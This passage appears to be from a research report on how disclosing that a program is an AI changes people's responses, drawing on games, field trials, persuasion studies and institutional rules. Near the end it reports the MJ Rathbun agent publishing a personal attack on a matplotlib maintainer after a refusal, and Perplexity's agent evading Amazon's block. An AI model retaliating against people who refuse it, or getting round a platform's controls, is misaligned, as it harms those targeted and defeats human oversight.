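In one version of the same experiment, players could not tell whether the other side had delegated the decision. They knew delegation was possible and expected it to be common, and 41% of decisions were delegated. If players had adjusted in proportion, the payoff index would have fallen to about 0.68, but it was 0.71, no lower than when players knew they were facing a human.

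This matters for the formula r = |m − h| × d, which divides people into those who believe they are dealing with a machine and those who believe they are dealing with a person. On this evidence, people who only wonder belong in the second group, so a survey meant to estimate m should count only respondents who had made up their minds. The evidence also suggests that faint suspicions about the clerk barely change her baseline. But the players made one decision per game and got no feedback, so a customer who grows suspicious over a long correspondence may behave differently.

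### What the pooled studies add

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 146 studies that compared human and artificial partners. They included only studies in which both kinds of partner performed equally well, so the comparison is close to changing only the label. They report each result as Hedges' g, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation.

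| Response | g | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement, such as guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Strategic behaviour in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |

If responses follow a bell curve, a g of −0.65 means that the average person facing a machine behaves less generously than about 74% of people facing a human. This g corresponds to a d of about 0.25. The averages for strategic behaviour and trust would give d values of 0.03 and 0.01, but neither average is distinguishable from zero.

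The differences between these averages fit the motives involved in each game. Someone who shares money with a stranger gets nothing back, so only kindness, fairness or guilt can motivate sharing, and those weaken when the stranger is a machine. Trusting a reliable partner can benefit the person who trusts, so even a selfish person will trust a machine as much as a human if they expect the same from both. Strategic games mix concern for others with self-interest, and the average effect across many of them can be near zero even if people exploit machines in some. For assessing a guarantee about fraud, the results on sharing and guilt are more useful than the average over strategic games.

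The evidence on prosocial behaviour comes from only nine studies, too few to show whether the effect varies with the setting and fewer than the ten that Zhou and colleagues required before testing for publication bias. If researchers who found no difference did not publish their results, the true effect is closer to zero than −0.65. The nine studies agreed fairly well, and the interval excludes small effects. But the studies in the review appeared between 2003 and 2024, which means few of the artificial partners could hold a conversation like a current language model.

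Results for trust varied between studies by more than chance would explain, so some settings probably have real effects that cancel out in the near-zero average. A shop whose customers trust machines less is still affected, even if customers elsewhere trust them more.

### Where the penalty shrinks or disappears

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the 2021 games with 600 people in Japan. Second players returned a person's trust in 66% of cases and a machine's in 56%. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rate was 41% with people and 42% with machines. Participants in Japan who exploited a machine rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States.

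The American figures in this comparison come from the 2021 study, so they do not confirm it independently. The paper's claim that exploitation is absent in Japan goes further than the data. The ten-point difference in returned trust was not significant, but the interval around it includes a substantial penalty. The evidence is stronger that the penalty was smaller in Japan than in the United States. A firm that operates in both countries needs a separate estimate for each.

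Cooperation depends on the partner's behaviour as well as its label. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,152 students in China for a prisoner's dilemma in which partners exchanged messages before choosing and played together only once. The partner was either another student or GPT-4 with one of three personas. The cooperative persona tried to help its partner, the selfish one pursued only its own interest, and the fair one balanced its own interest against the common good, giving its own slightly more weight.

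With the labels disclosed, students cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with each other. The difference was 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. They cooperated less with the cooperative agents, by 0.52 standard deviations, and least with the selfish ones. Students cooperated more with the fair agents than with the cooperative ones even though the fair agents sometimes broke their promises and the cooperative agents always kept theirs.

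The experiment doesn't quite support the conclusion that a faithful copy of a kind and patient shop clerk would be exploited, because it never had a person play the cooperative role. People may take advantage of anyone who always cooperates, whether human or machine. In a second setting, Wang and colleagues told students only that they might face a machine or a human. The main results were the same, which suggests that much of the difference between personas came from their behaviour.

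Although cooperation rates were equal, students agreed to cooperate more often with fair agents than with other students, and then broke those agreements more often. A shop that cared about broken promises in particular would still be worse off with the label.

Conversation can have a larger effect. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, mostly against GPT-5.2. After each round there was an 80% chance of another with the same partner. Without chat, participants cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. One exchange of messages before play raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it to 85%. People who chatted with another person before every round cooperated about eight percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI before every round.

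Anwar and Georgalos found no machine penalty when partners could talk. But they did not run a version in which people played each other without chatting, so their experiment can't show whether conversation removed a penalty or there was none to begin with. GPT-5.2 also behaved differently from the human partners. It opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first, so some of the high cooperation was a response to a reliable partner.

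People's strategies changed even though their cooperation did not fall. Against a human, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, which repeats the partner's last move and so punishes a defection immediately. An estimated 40% of players used it against a human, and none used it against the AI. An estimated 40% cooperated unconditionally against the AI, compared with 15% against a human. Because nearly everyone cooperated, partners rarely defected, so the data cannot cleanly separate the two strategies.

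If the difference is real, it bears on safety more directly than the machine penalty does. People behave well partly because others retaliate when they don't, and participants who cooperate with a machine whatever it does remove that check. This does no harm as long as the machine behaves well, but an imitator that has copied a person's occasional lapses might meet less resistance to them than the person did. A study that measured only cooperation would miss this problem, because less retaliation would appear in its results as more cooperation.

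In larger groups, the label can stop having an effect. In *Normative Equivalence in human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put three people and one bot in each group to play ten rounds of a public goods game. Each member had 100 tokens per round and decided how many to contribute to a common pot, which the experimenters increased by half and divided equally. Participants saw only the group's total contribution. Some groups believed the bot was a fourth person, and others knew it was an AI.

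The AI label changed average contributions by 0.4 tokens, and the results rule out a difference larger than five tokens. Five tokens is a small part of the endowment but about an eighth of the roughly 40 tokens people typically contributed.

In the first version of their paper, from January 2026, Mutzner and colleagues concluded that cooperative norms "extend seamlessly to artificial partners". In the August 2026 version, they call the finding "bounded", confine it to mixed groups with anonymous, aggregate feedback, and say they do not claim that people see AI as morally equivalent to humans. They also cite other research that found a clear penalty when participants believed all their partners were machines. That penalty disappeared only when players could both reward and punish each other.

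The narrower claim is right because participants had little chance to react to the bot. It sometimes contributed everything and sometimes nothing, and even this difference had no detectable effect on what the others contributed. In the bargaining game, by contrast, players could make each opponent a separate offer, and they offered less to those marked as AI. A label probably does the most harm where people can direct their response at whoever carries it, as in emails to a shop.

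### Expecting a machine to reason well

A label can also change behaviour when kindness is not a motive. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, used a beauty contest, in which each of three players picks a whole number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to choose randomly, averaging 50, should pick roughly two-thirds of that, or a lower number if they expect the others to reason the same way. If everyone reasons this way without limit, they all pick zero.

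The 72 students in the experiment chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. More of them chose zero against the models, and those who did said they expected the models to reason well or, more surprisingly, to cooperate. The shift came mainly from students who had shown strong strategic reasoning in other tasks.

Both models picked 50, so the students had overestimated them. The students didn't know this when they chose, so the shift came from what they believed about the machines. But they all played against humans first and the models later, and practice might have led some to choose lower numbers in a later contest anyway. Barak and Costa-Gomes gave no feedback between tasks, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

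The result suggests that the bicycle dealer's shrewdest buyers may change how they bargain the most when a program replaces her. Those who expect the program to calculate well might make a first offer closer to a fair price, while those who expect it to be accommodating might start lower. The average response could stay the same even if the few customers most able to find a weakness changed theirs a lot.

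### Carrying the results over to a real job

For an assessor estimating the label's effect on the clerk's shop, the closest game is the one in which a second player can return the first player's trust or take everything. The clerk trusts the customer by refunding a broken cup without asking for a photograph, and the customer can be honest or take the money. American second players took everything in 25% of cases when the first player was a person and in 66% when it was a machine.

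There are at least three ways to apply this result to a fraud rate of five in a thousand, and they give very different answers.

| Method | Frauds per thousand under the label |
|---|---|
| Add the difference of about 41 percentage points | 421 |
| Multiply the odds of fraud by 6.0, the ratio of the odds in the game | 29 |
| Multiply the rate of fraud by 2.7, the ratio of the rates in the game | 13 |

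The game can't show which method is right, because a quarter of its players exploited another person, while only one customer in two hundred cheats the clerk. The highest figure is hard to believe, since it would require two-fifths of the shop's customers to be honest only because they would feel guilty about lying to the clerk. In the game, only guilt and a sense of fairness held players back. A customer who lies about a parcel also breaks the law and leaves a name and address. Those deterrents remain when a program reads the email, so even the lowest figure could be too high.

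The choice of experiment affects the estimate as much as the method does. In Japan, the share who took everything rose from 34% to 44%, a ratio of 1.3, which would give between six and seven frauds per thousand. In the experiment with ChatGPT, players who had received trust returned 2.35 of a possible six units to the AI, about 8% less than the 2.55 returned to a person.

The games therefore give good reason to expect that some people will treat a labelled copy worse than they treated the person, especially when they can gain from it without feeling guilty. But a shop can't put a value of d from these games straight into the bound. To estimate d, it needs a trial with its own customers or, failing that, field evidence from similar work, such as selling and collecting debts.

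## Estimating the effect on advice, sales, collection and assessment

In the laboratory games, players mostly chose between treating a partner well and taking more for themselves. A shop's customers also decide whether to believe what they read, buy what the shop offers and pay what they owe. A machine label can change all of these decisions, even among people who would never cheat. Several firms have run trials large enough to measure the effect.

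### Aversion and appreciation

*Algorithm aversion* means giving advice or work less weight because it comes from an algorithm, and *algorithm appreciation* means giving it more. The first term comes from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. Some participants first saw how well a statistical model forecast outcomes such as students' performance on a business degree. All participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model's performance were less likely to choose it, although it made smaller errors than the human forecasters did. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) summarizes the finding by saying that people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a human's.

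Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite in 2019. They asked people for an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then showed them some advice and let them revise their answer. Everyone saw the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Those told it came from an algorithm moved their estimates further towards it.

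The two results are compatible, because the 2015 participants avoided the model after seeing it make mistakes. A shop that tests its program for a week, before customers notice any errors, might therefore overestimate how much they will rely on it later.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated each setting on whether people see AI as more capable than humans there and whether the task calls for personal treatment. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations where it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, and favoured humans by 0.50 in all other settings. MIT Sloan's examples are fraud detection for the first kind of setting, and therapy, medical diagnosis and job interviews for the second.

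The clerk's job includes both kinds. Customers may trust a program more than her to find a lost parcel in a database, but trust it less to deal with a wedding present that arrived broken. The two effects could nearly cancel in an average over all her conversations, which would hide both.

A second review, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a weaker aversion to AI, averaging 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and shrank over time, and in the most recent years it was close to zero for judgements of competence. The two reviews had conflicting results for robots, which drew more appreciation than disembodied algorithms in one and the most negative responses in the other. An assessor should therefore be cautious about adjusting an estimate for a product's form.

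If responses follow a bell curve, gaps of 0.50, 0.27 and 0.21 standard deviations correspond to total variation distances of about 0.20, 0.11 and 0.08. But many of these studies asked people for their preferences or their ratings of an answer, while the bound depends on what people do after receiving the answer. Field experiments come closer to measuring that behavior.

### Selling

In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from a chatbot or from human workers. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed that before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

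The calls were highly structured, and the chatbot was the same with and without the disclosure, so nearly all of the drop comes from the disclosure itself. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The effect was smaller when the disclosure came later in the call and when customers had previous experience with AI. A shop in the EU cannot delay the disclosure, because it has to inform people no later than the first interaction.

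A large relative change can still be a small total variation distance. If one customer in ten buys from the undisclosed chatbot, about one in fifty buys from the disclosed one, and d for that decision is 0.08. If only one in a hundred buys from the undisclosed chatbot, d is 0.008. An assessor therefore needs the firm's own purchase rate as well as the 79.7% reduction to estimate d.

The effect of the drop in sales on safety depends on the bad event. If the bad event is customers taking out loans they can't afford, a labelled copy of a salesman will do less damage than he did, because fewer people will buy anything. But the firm will want to recover the lost sales, and once it rewrites the script to do so, the program is no longer a copy of the salesman, and his record is little evidence of how safe it is.

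The chatbots in this experiment were much simpler than today's, and the trend Zehnle and colleagues describe suggests that customers may now react less strongly to the label. The study is therefore better evidence that a label alone can greatly change results in a real business than that it would cut a current program's sales by four-fifths.

### Collecting debts

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese online lender that uses both AI and human callers to collect debts. Each month the lender set aside a random tenth of its larger newly overdue debts. AI called half of these borrowers through the fifth day after the missed payment, and people called the other half. From the sixth day, people called both groups.

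By day five, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the human callers. The gap narrowed to 2 points by day ten and 0.8 points by day thirty, but hardly narrowed further over the next eleven months. Borrowers who had first heard from the AI were one to two percentage points more likely to pay late in each of the following twelve months.

Small debts stayed with the AI permanently, so Choi and colleagues could also compare debts just below the lender's cut-off of 300 yuan (about $42) with debts just above it. In that comparison, the AI was 9 points behind after a month and still about 5 points behind after a year.

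Promises may explain part of the gap. In the first answered call, the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI than with human callers, and those who promised the AI were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding. This fits the laboratory finding that people feel less guilty about letting a machine down.

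The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the AI was also a worse debt collector. It sorted what borrowers said into seven categories and replied from a script, in a voice that people easily recognised as synthetic. Software upgrades between August and October 2021 raised early collections by 3 points, although borrowers could presumably still tell that a machine was calling, so skill mattered. But skill probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because when an inexperienced person made the first calls, the shortfall disappeared within days, whereas some of the AI's lasted a year.

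*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two field experiments in which undisclosed AI agents collected 49% to 94% more than human workers when the emotion the agents displayed suited the situation. The programs in the two papers may have differed in many ways, so comparing their results can't measure the effect of disclosure.

The lender's data also show how a program can distort the human baseline. After the 2021 upgrade, the AI resolved more of the easy cases in the first five days, leaving harder ones for the human callers who took over on day six, and those callers collected 3 points less. Anyone who compared the program with them would have underestimated how well people do the job. A shop can avoid this by having the clerk handle a random share of conversations from start to finish.

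### Interviewing applicants

The largest trial of AI interviewers contradicts the idea that people reject machines wherever they want personal treatment. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent disclosed at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, and applicants knew this.

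Applicants received job offers after 9.73% of AI interviews and 8.70% of human ones, a relative increase of 12%. Those interviewed by the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. The 2026 version of the paper also reports that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

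Among applicants who could choose, 78% chose the AI. In the AI condition, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and another 7% of interviews had technical problems. Applicants rated the AI conversation as less natural, but fewer reported gender discrimination (3.30%, compared with 5.98% after human interviews).

These results don't rule out harm from the label. The AI covered slightly more of the required topics and conducted more consistent interviews, and these strengths could have outweighed some aversion. The AI also wasn't a copy of any recruiter, so its success supports the product rather than an argument from imitation. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) also points out that the trial covers one provider, one labour market and one family of jobs.

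Letting people choose between a human and a machine creates a further problem for guarantees, because the two groups may differ from the start. In the choice condition, applicants who chose the AI had lower language and analytical scores than those who chose a person. If a shop let customers choose between the clerk and the program, those who planned to lie might prefer the program. The program's fraud rate would then be higher than the clerk's, even if each customer would have behaved the same way with either, and the clerk's rate would fall below her old baseline.

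The recruiters changed their behaviour too. They gave AI-interviewed applicants higher interview scores, but when deciding on offers they put less weight on those scores and more on a language test. Jabarian and Henkel can't attribute this wholly to the machine, because recruiters in the human condition reviewed only their own interviews, and recruiters may rely less on any interview they did not conduct. Either way, colleagues may treat an imitator's work differently from the demonstrator's.

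### What people show an AI assessor

A candidate who knows that a machine will assess her may emphasize the traits she thinks will score well. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants, in which people presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive to an AI assessor than to a human one.

In one study, people rated how analytical their approach to tasks was on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.42 for people who were not being assessed, 5.60 for those who expected a human assessor, and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. Candidates therefore adjust their answers for a human assessor too. The human baseline already includes that adjustment, so the response shift is the 0.25 difference between the human and AI groups.

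Small shifts in an average can change who gets a job. If an employer accepted everyone who scored above 6, 27% of the participants would pass with an AI assessor but not with a human. That figure includes only changes in one direction, and it depends on participants' descriptions of themselves. In other studies, Goergen and colleagues had participants rank their qualities for a real place in a research pool, and those assessed by an algorithm again ranked analytical qualities higher.

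People's beliefs about what machines value seem to cause the shift. It reversed when the researchers asked participants to think of reasons an algorithm might value emotion and intuition. It shrank but did not disappear when they told participants that an AI would do the first assessment but a person would make the final decision.

This belief is wrong about an imitator, which is designed to favor whatever the recruiter favored. It could score every answer exactly as she would have and still select different people, because applicants give it different answers. They aren't trying to exploit or mistreat the program, so an assessor who looked only for fraud and abuse would miss the change.

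### Feeling heard, and other ratings

Labels also affect how people feel about a reply. In research by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, summarised by the University of Southern California, people felt less heard once they learned that a message came from an AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* adds that the AI's messages were generally better received than the human ones, but that the two were received equally well when accurately labelled. The AI's better writing roughly offset the label's negative effect. A faithful copy of the clerk would write no better than she does, so it would have nothing to offset that effect.

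Medical advice shows a similar pattern. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated advice labelled as human 0.28 standard deviations more reliable and 0.27 more empathetic than advice labelled as AI. They rated advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI no better than advice labelled as AI. If a shop has the clerk check some of the program's replies, telling customers so probably wouldn't restore their confidence.

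Ratings don't always predict behaviour, however. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) tested trust with real money. One player wrote a message, sometimes with AI help, to persuade another to send them points. But disclosing the AI's help hardly changed how many points the other player sent. A person still signed the message and kept the money, so the result applies better to a clerk who uses a writing tool than to a program that replaces the clerk.

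### Persuasion

If labeling arguments as AI-generated made people more resistant to them, a labeled AI copy of a persuasive person would be less persuasive than the original. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of labels on 1,601 Americans, who each read a message arguing for one of four policies. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but some readers were told that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and some were told nothing about the author. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, but the difference was not statistically significant.

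The title is slightly stronger than the data support. The interval runs from a loss of 2.89 points to a gain of 0.80, so the label could be removing as much as 30% of the persuasive effect. Among readers who believed the label, the estimated loss was 1.82 points. But even a 2.89-point loss would leave most of the effect intact.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) is a newer test that used conversations instead of fixed messages. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. The effect fell to 6.3 points when the notice also disclosed the chatbot's instructions, including that it was to persuade people and conceal this aim.

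This doesn't show that people respond identically to humans and machines. In every group, including the one with no label, 98% to 99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. The label could hardly change what they believed, so it would have had almost no effect however large d was. The fixed messages are better evidence of the effect of the belief itself, because only 31% of readers thought an AI had written them when there was no label.

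Other studies report that labels reduce persuasion, but they often measure how people rate the message, not whether it changes their opinion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI author. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that the label made people think headlines less accurate and less worth sharing, whether the headlines were true or false. People can rate an argument lower because of its source and still change their opinion after reading it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), which had 2,610 participants, a plain AI label had no effect. Stronger warnings that the AI tended to flatter its users lowered participants' opinion of it but had little effect on how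 far they followed its advice.

Two differences may explain why sales fell by four-fifths in the sales experiment despite the persuasion results above. Taking a loan costs money, unlike changing an opinion in a survey. Customers could also cut a sales call short, and the disclosed calls were much shorter, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required their participants to stay for at least two exchanges. Most of a label's effect may come from making people less willing to engage at all. The persuasion results may therefore be the better guide for a program that customers have to deal with to get their money back.

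### How each direction affects a guarantee

When people are averse to machines, the program loses some of the cooperation that the demonstrator relied on. Suppose the clerk warns customers who bought a faulty kettle to stop using it, and 90% do. If the program sends the same warning without error but only 80% obey, twice as many customers keep using a dangerous kettle.

Appreciation takes away checks that the demonstrator faced. Suppose 2% of the clerk's replies contain a mistake, such as the wrong charger for a laptop, and the program copies her so well that it makes the same mistakes equally often. A mistake does harm only if the customer fails to catch it:

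harmful mistakes = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

The clerk makes mistakes in 2% of replies. If sceptical customers catch 50% of them, ten replies per thousand contain a harmful mistake (0.02 × 0.50 = 0.010). If customers question the program less and catch only 20% of its mistakes, the figure is sixteen per thousand (0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016). Harm rises by 60% even though the program copies the clerk perfectly. To bring harm back to ten mistakes per thousand, the program would have to make mistakes in only 1.25% of replies, fewer than the clerk does.

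The average response shift behind this increase is small. Customers respond as before to the 98% of replies that are correct, and their chance of missing an error rises by 0.30 in the other 2%, so r is 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006. For a single reply, the additive bound allows an increase of 0.006, and the actual increase equals this because the whole shift falls on the bad event.

The shop's own figures would probably show an improvement even though harm had increased. If customers complain about every mistake they catch, complaints fall from ten per thousand replies to four while harm rises from ten to sixteen. To see the problem, the shop has to check a random sample of replies itself.

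Aversion has the opposite effect on mistakes. If customers distrusted the program and caught 70% of its errors, errors would do harm in only six cases per thousand. The same distrust makes them ignore the kettle warning, so an assessor can't call aversion safe or unsafe without listing the bad events that matter in the job.

People may be most likely to prefer a machine to a human when it enforces rules. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) found across five studies that consumers rated AI more favourably than humans when its role was to uphold existing moral rules, because they did not suspect it of ulterior motives. Some customers who are refused a refund suspect the clerk of trying to save the shop money, and appeal to her manager. If they think a program has no such motive, fewer will appeal and more of its wrongful refusals will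 stand. The studies measured opinions of the enforcer, so a shop would need to count appeals to know whether this happens.

The table compares the evidence by setting. "SD" means standard deviations.

| Setting and source | Direction of the shift | Size | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks where AI seems more capable and personal treatment unnecessary, Qin and colleagues | Towards AI | 0.27 SD | Large review, but attitudes show more appreciation than behaviour |
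| All other tasks, Qin and colleagues | Away from AI | 0.50 SD | Large review; a second one finds a weaker and shrinking aversion overall |
| Sales calls, Luo and colleagues | Fewer purchases | Down by more than 79.7% | Strong for the label itself, but with chatbots from 2019 or earlier |
| Debt collection, Choi and colleagues | Less repayment, fewer promises | 12 points by day five, 0.8 after human callers take over | Strong for the switch to AI, weak for the label, because skill differed too |
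| Job interviews, Jabarian and Henkel | More offers | From 8.70% to 9.73% | Strong for one labour market; does not isolate the label |
| Self-presentation to an assessor, Goergen and colleagues | More analytical | 0.25 points on a seven-point scale | Strong for the direction; the size rests on self-description |
| Written political messages, Gallegos and colleagues | Little or none | 1.04 points less, out of about 10 | Good test of the belief; a loss of up to 2.89 points remains possible |
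| Chatbot persuasion, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None from the label | Any effect under 3.7 points, out of about 13 | Strong for the notice, weak for the belief, because nearly everyone already knew |
| Enforcing existing rules, Nyilasy and colleagues | Towards AI | Better ratings across five studies | Moderate for opinions, weak for whether people appeal less |

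## Allowing for institutions that have separate rules for machines

Experimenters measure the average shift in people's responses, but individuals react differently. Some customers treat a program as they treated the clerk, while others lie to it or hang up. Institutions such as banks, websites and regulators mostly respond by rule, and a rule can apply to all machines and no people, so an action that always worked for the human demonstrator may never work for the machine that imitates her.

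An institution that reliably checks who is acting has m = 1 and h = 0 in the formula r = |m − h| × d. If it admits every person and refuses every machine, d = 1, so r = 1 for that step. A single step like this makes the additive bound useless. The ratio bound also fails, because no person is ever refused for being a machine.

However, rules are easier to study than customers' feelings, because an assessor can often read a rule, find out when it applies and work out what the program will do next.

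### Access

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon's conditions of use require such agents to identify themselves. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025), Amazon's lawyer, told Perplexity to stop presenting Comet as Google Chrome and to respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do in its store. According to the letter, Amazon blocked the agent in August 2025, and Perplexity released a version that bypassed the block within 24 hours.

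As long as Amazon's servers did not distinguish the agent from Chrome, they responded to its clicks as they would have to the customer's. The environment was fair in the theorem's sense, but only because the agent was disguised. Amazon wanted the agent labeled so that it could respond to it differently.

Kaba argued that Amazon needs to know which visitors are agents to monitor them, that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option, and that attackers could hijack it to steal customers' data. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermines its advertising and upselling. An assessor doesn't have to decide who is right, because the block affects the agent in the same way whatever Amazon's motive.

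On 9 March 2026, federal judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems. She found strong evidence that the company had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended her order during the appeal and threw it out on 4 August. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its August ruling in place in September.

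The court reasoned that the agent is "a tool, not a person", so the user had accessed Amazon's computers and Perplexity had not. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the ruling covers only the meaning of "access" in the computer-fraud laws. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments added to McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users themselves.

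Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, although Meta had said that the agent cannot see passwords. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

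The appeals court attributed the agent's click to the user, as if she had clicked herself, while Amazon objects to the click because software made it. A ruling that treats an agent as an extension of its user doesn't make the environment fair if the website can still turn the agent away. A guarantee for a shopping agent also needs a date, because an assessment from April 2026 would have described a different environment from one written in August or October.

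### A refusal that no person had received

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to speed up matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts that is maintained by volunteers. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* explains that Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request because only human contributors could work on that issue. The agent then researched him and published an angry post attacking his character.

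Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, gives two reasons for the refusal. The project requires a human in the loop for new code, to limit the burden on volunteers. It had also set this issue aside for beginners. He had spent longer writing up the issue than the change itself would have taken him, so that a newcomer could learn from it, and having an agent make the change would waste that effort.

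The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted it from a person either. But they would probably have given a human beginner advice and a suggestion for what to try next.

Records of human contributors could not have covered this refusal directly. They include many refusals for bugs, poor style or duplicated work, after which programmers fixed the fault, asked a question or gave up. The closest cases are probably those in which a maintainer turns away an experienced programmer because an issue is reserved for beginners. But that programmer could come back for a different issue, while an agent working alone would face the same rule again.

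As with the bicycle dealer's records, several rules could fit equally well. A copy might learn to accept whatever a maintainer decides, to accept any reason in the project's guidelines, or to accept only reasons that concern the code and contest all others. A copy that learned the last rule would contest the decision the first time a project refused it for being a machine.

PC Gamer quotes Shambaugh as saying that the post used the language of oppression. People have written a great deal about being excluded because of what they are, much of it in justified protest. A model trained on that writing might treat a rule about machines as another case of such exclusion. This explanation is a guess, but it illustrates how human examples can match the wording of a situation and still be a poor guide to it.

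The imitator in the theorems might have avoided the problem by consulting its demonstrator. MJ Rathbun's operator discouraged such consultation. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

The case is weak evidence about imitation, because the agent was not a copy of any programmer. Its instruction file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down". It is also uncertain who was responsible for the post. In a later article, Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI.

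An assessor can still use the case to see what a refusal might add to the risk. If q is the share of attempts that institutions refuse, then

risk = (1 − q) × risk when admitted + q × risk after refusal

Suppose a programmer causes serious trouble in one of every 10,000 contributions, and a machine copy of her does so at the same rate in projects that admit it. If 30% of projects refuse the copy because it is a machine, and it causes serious trouble after one in 1,000 of those refusals, its overall rate is 0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.00037. That is 3.7 times her rate, even though the copy imitates her perfectly in every situation she has faced.

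### Liability

Shambaugh worries that hiring, journalism and the law assume that people can trace an action to an individual and hold that person accountable. Nobody could do this with MJ Rathbun until its operator came forward, and even then the operator stayed anonymous. When a business runs a program under its own name, it is much easier to find someone to hold accountable.

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but another page of the website said the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal rejected this and awarded him about C$650 in damages,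 holding the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

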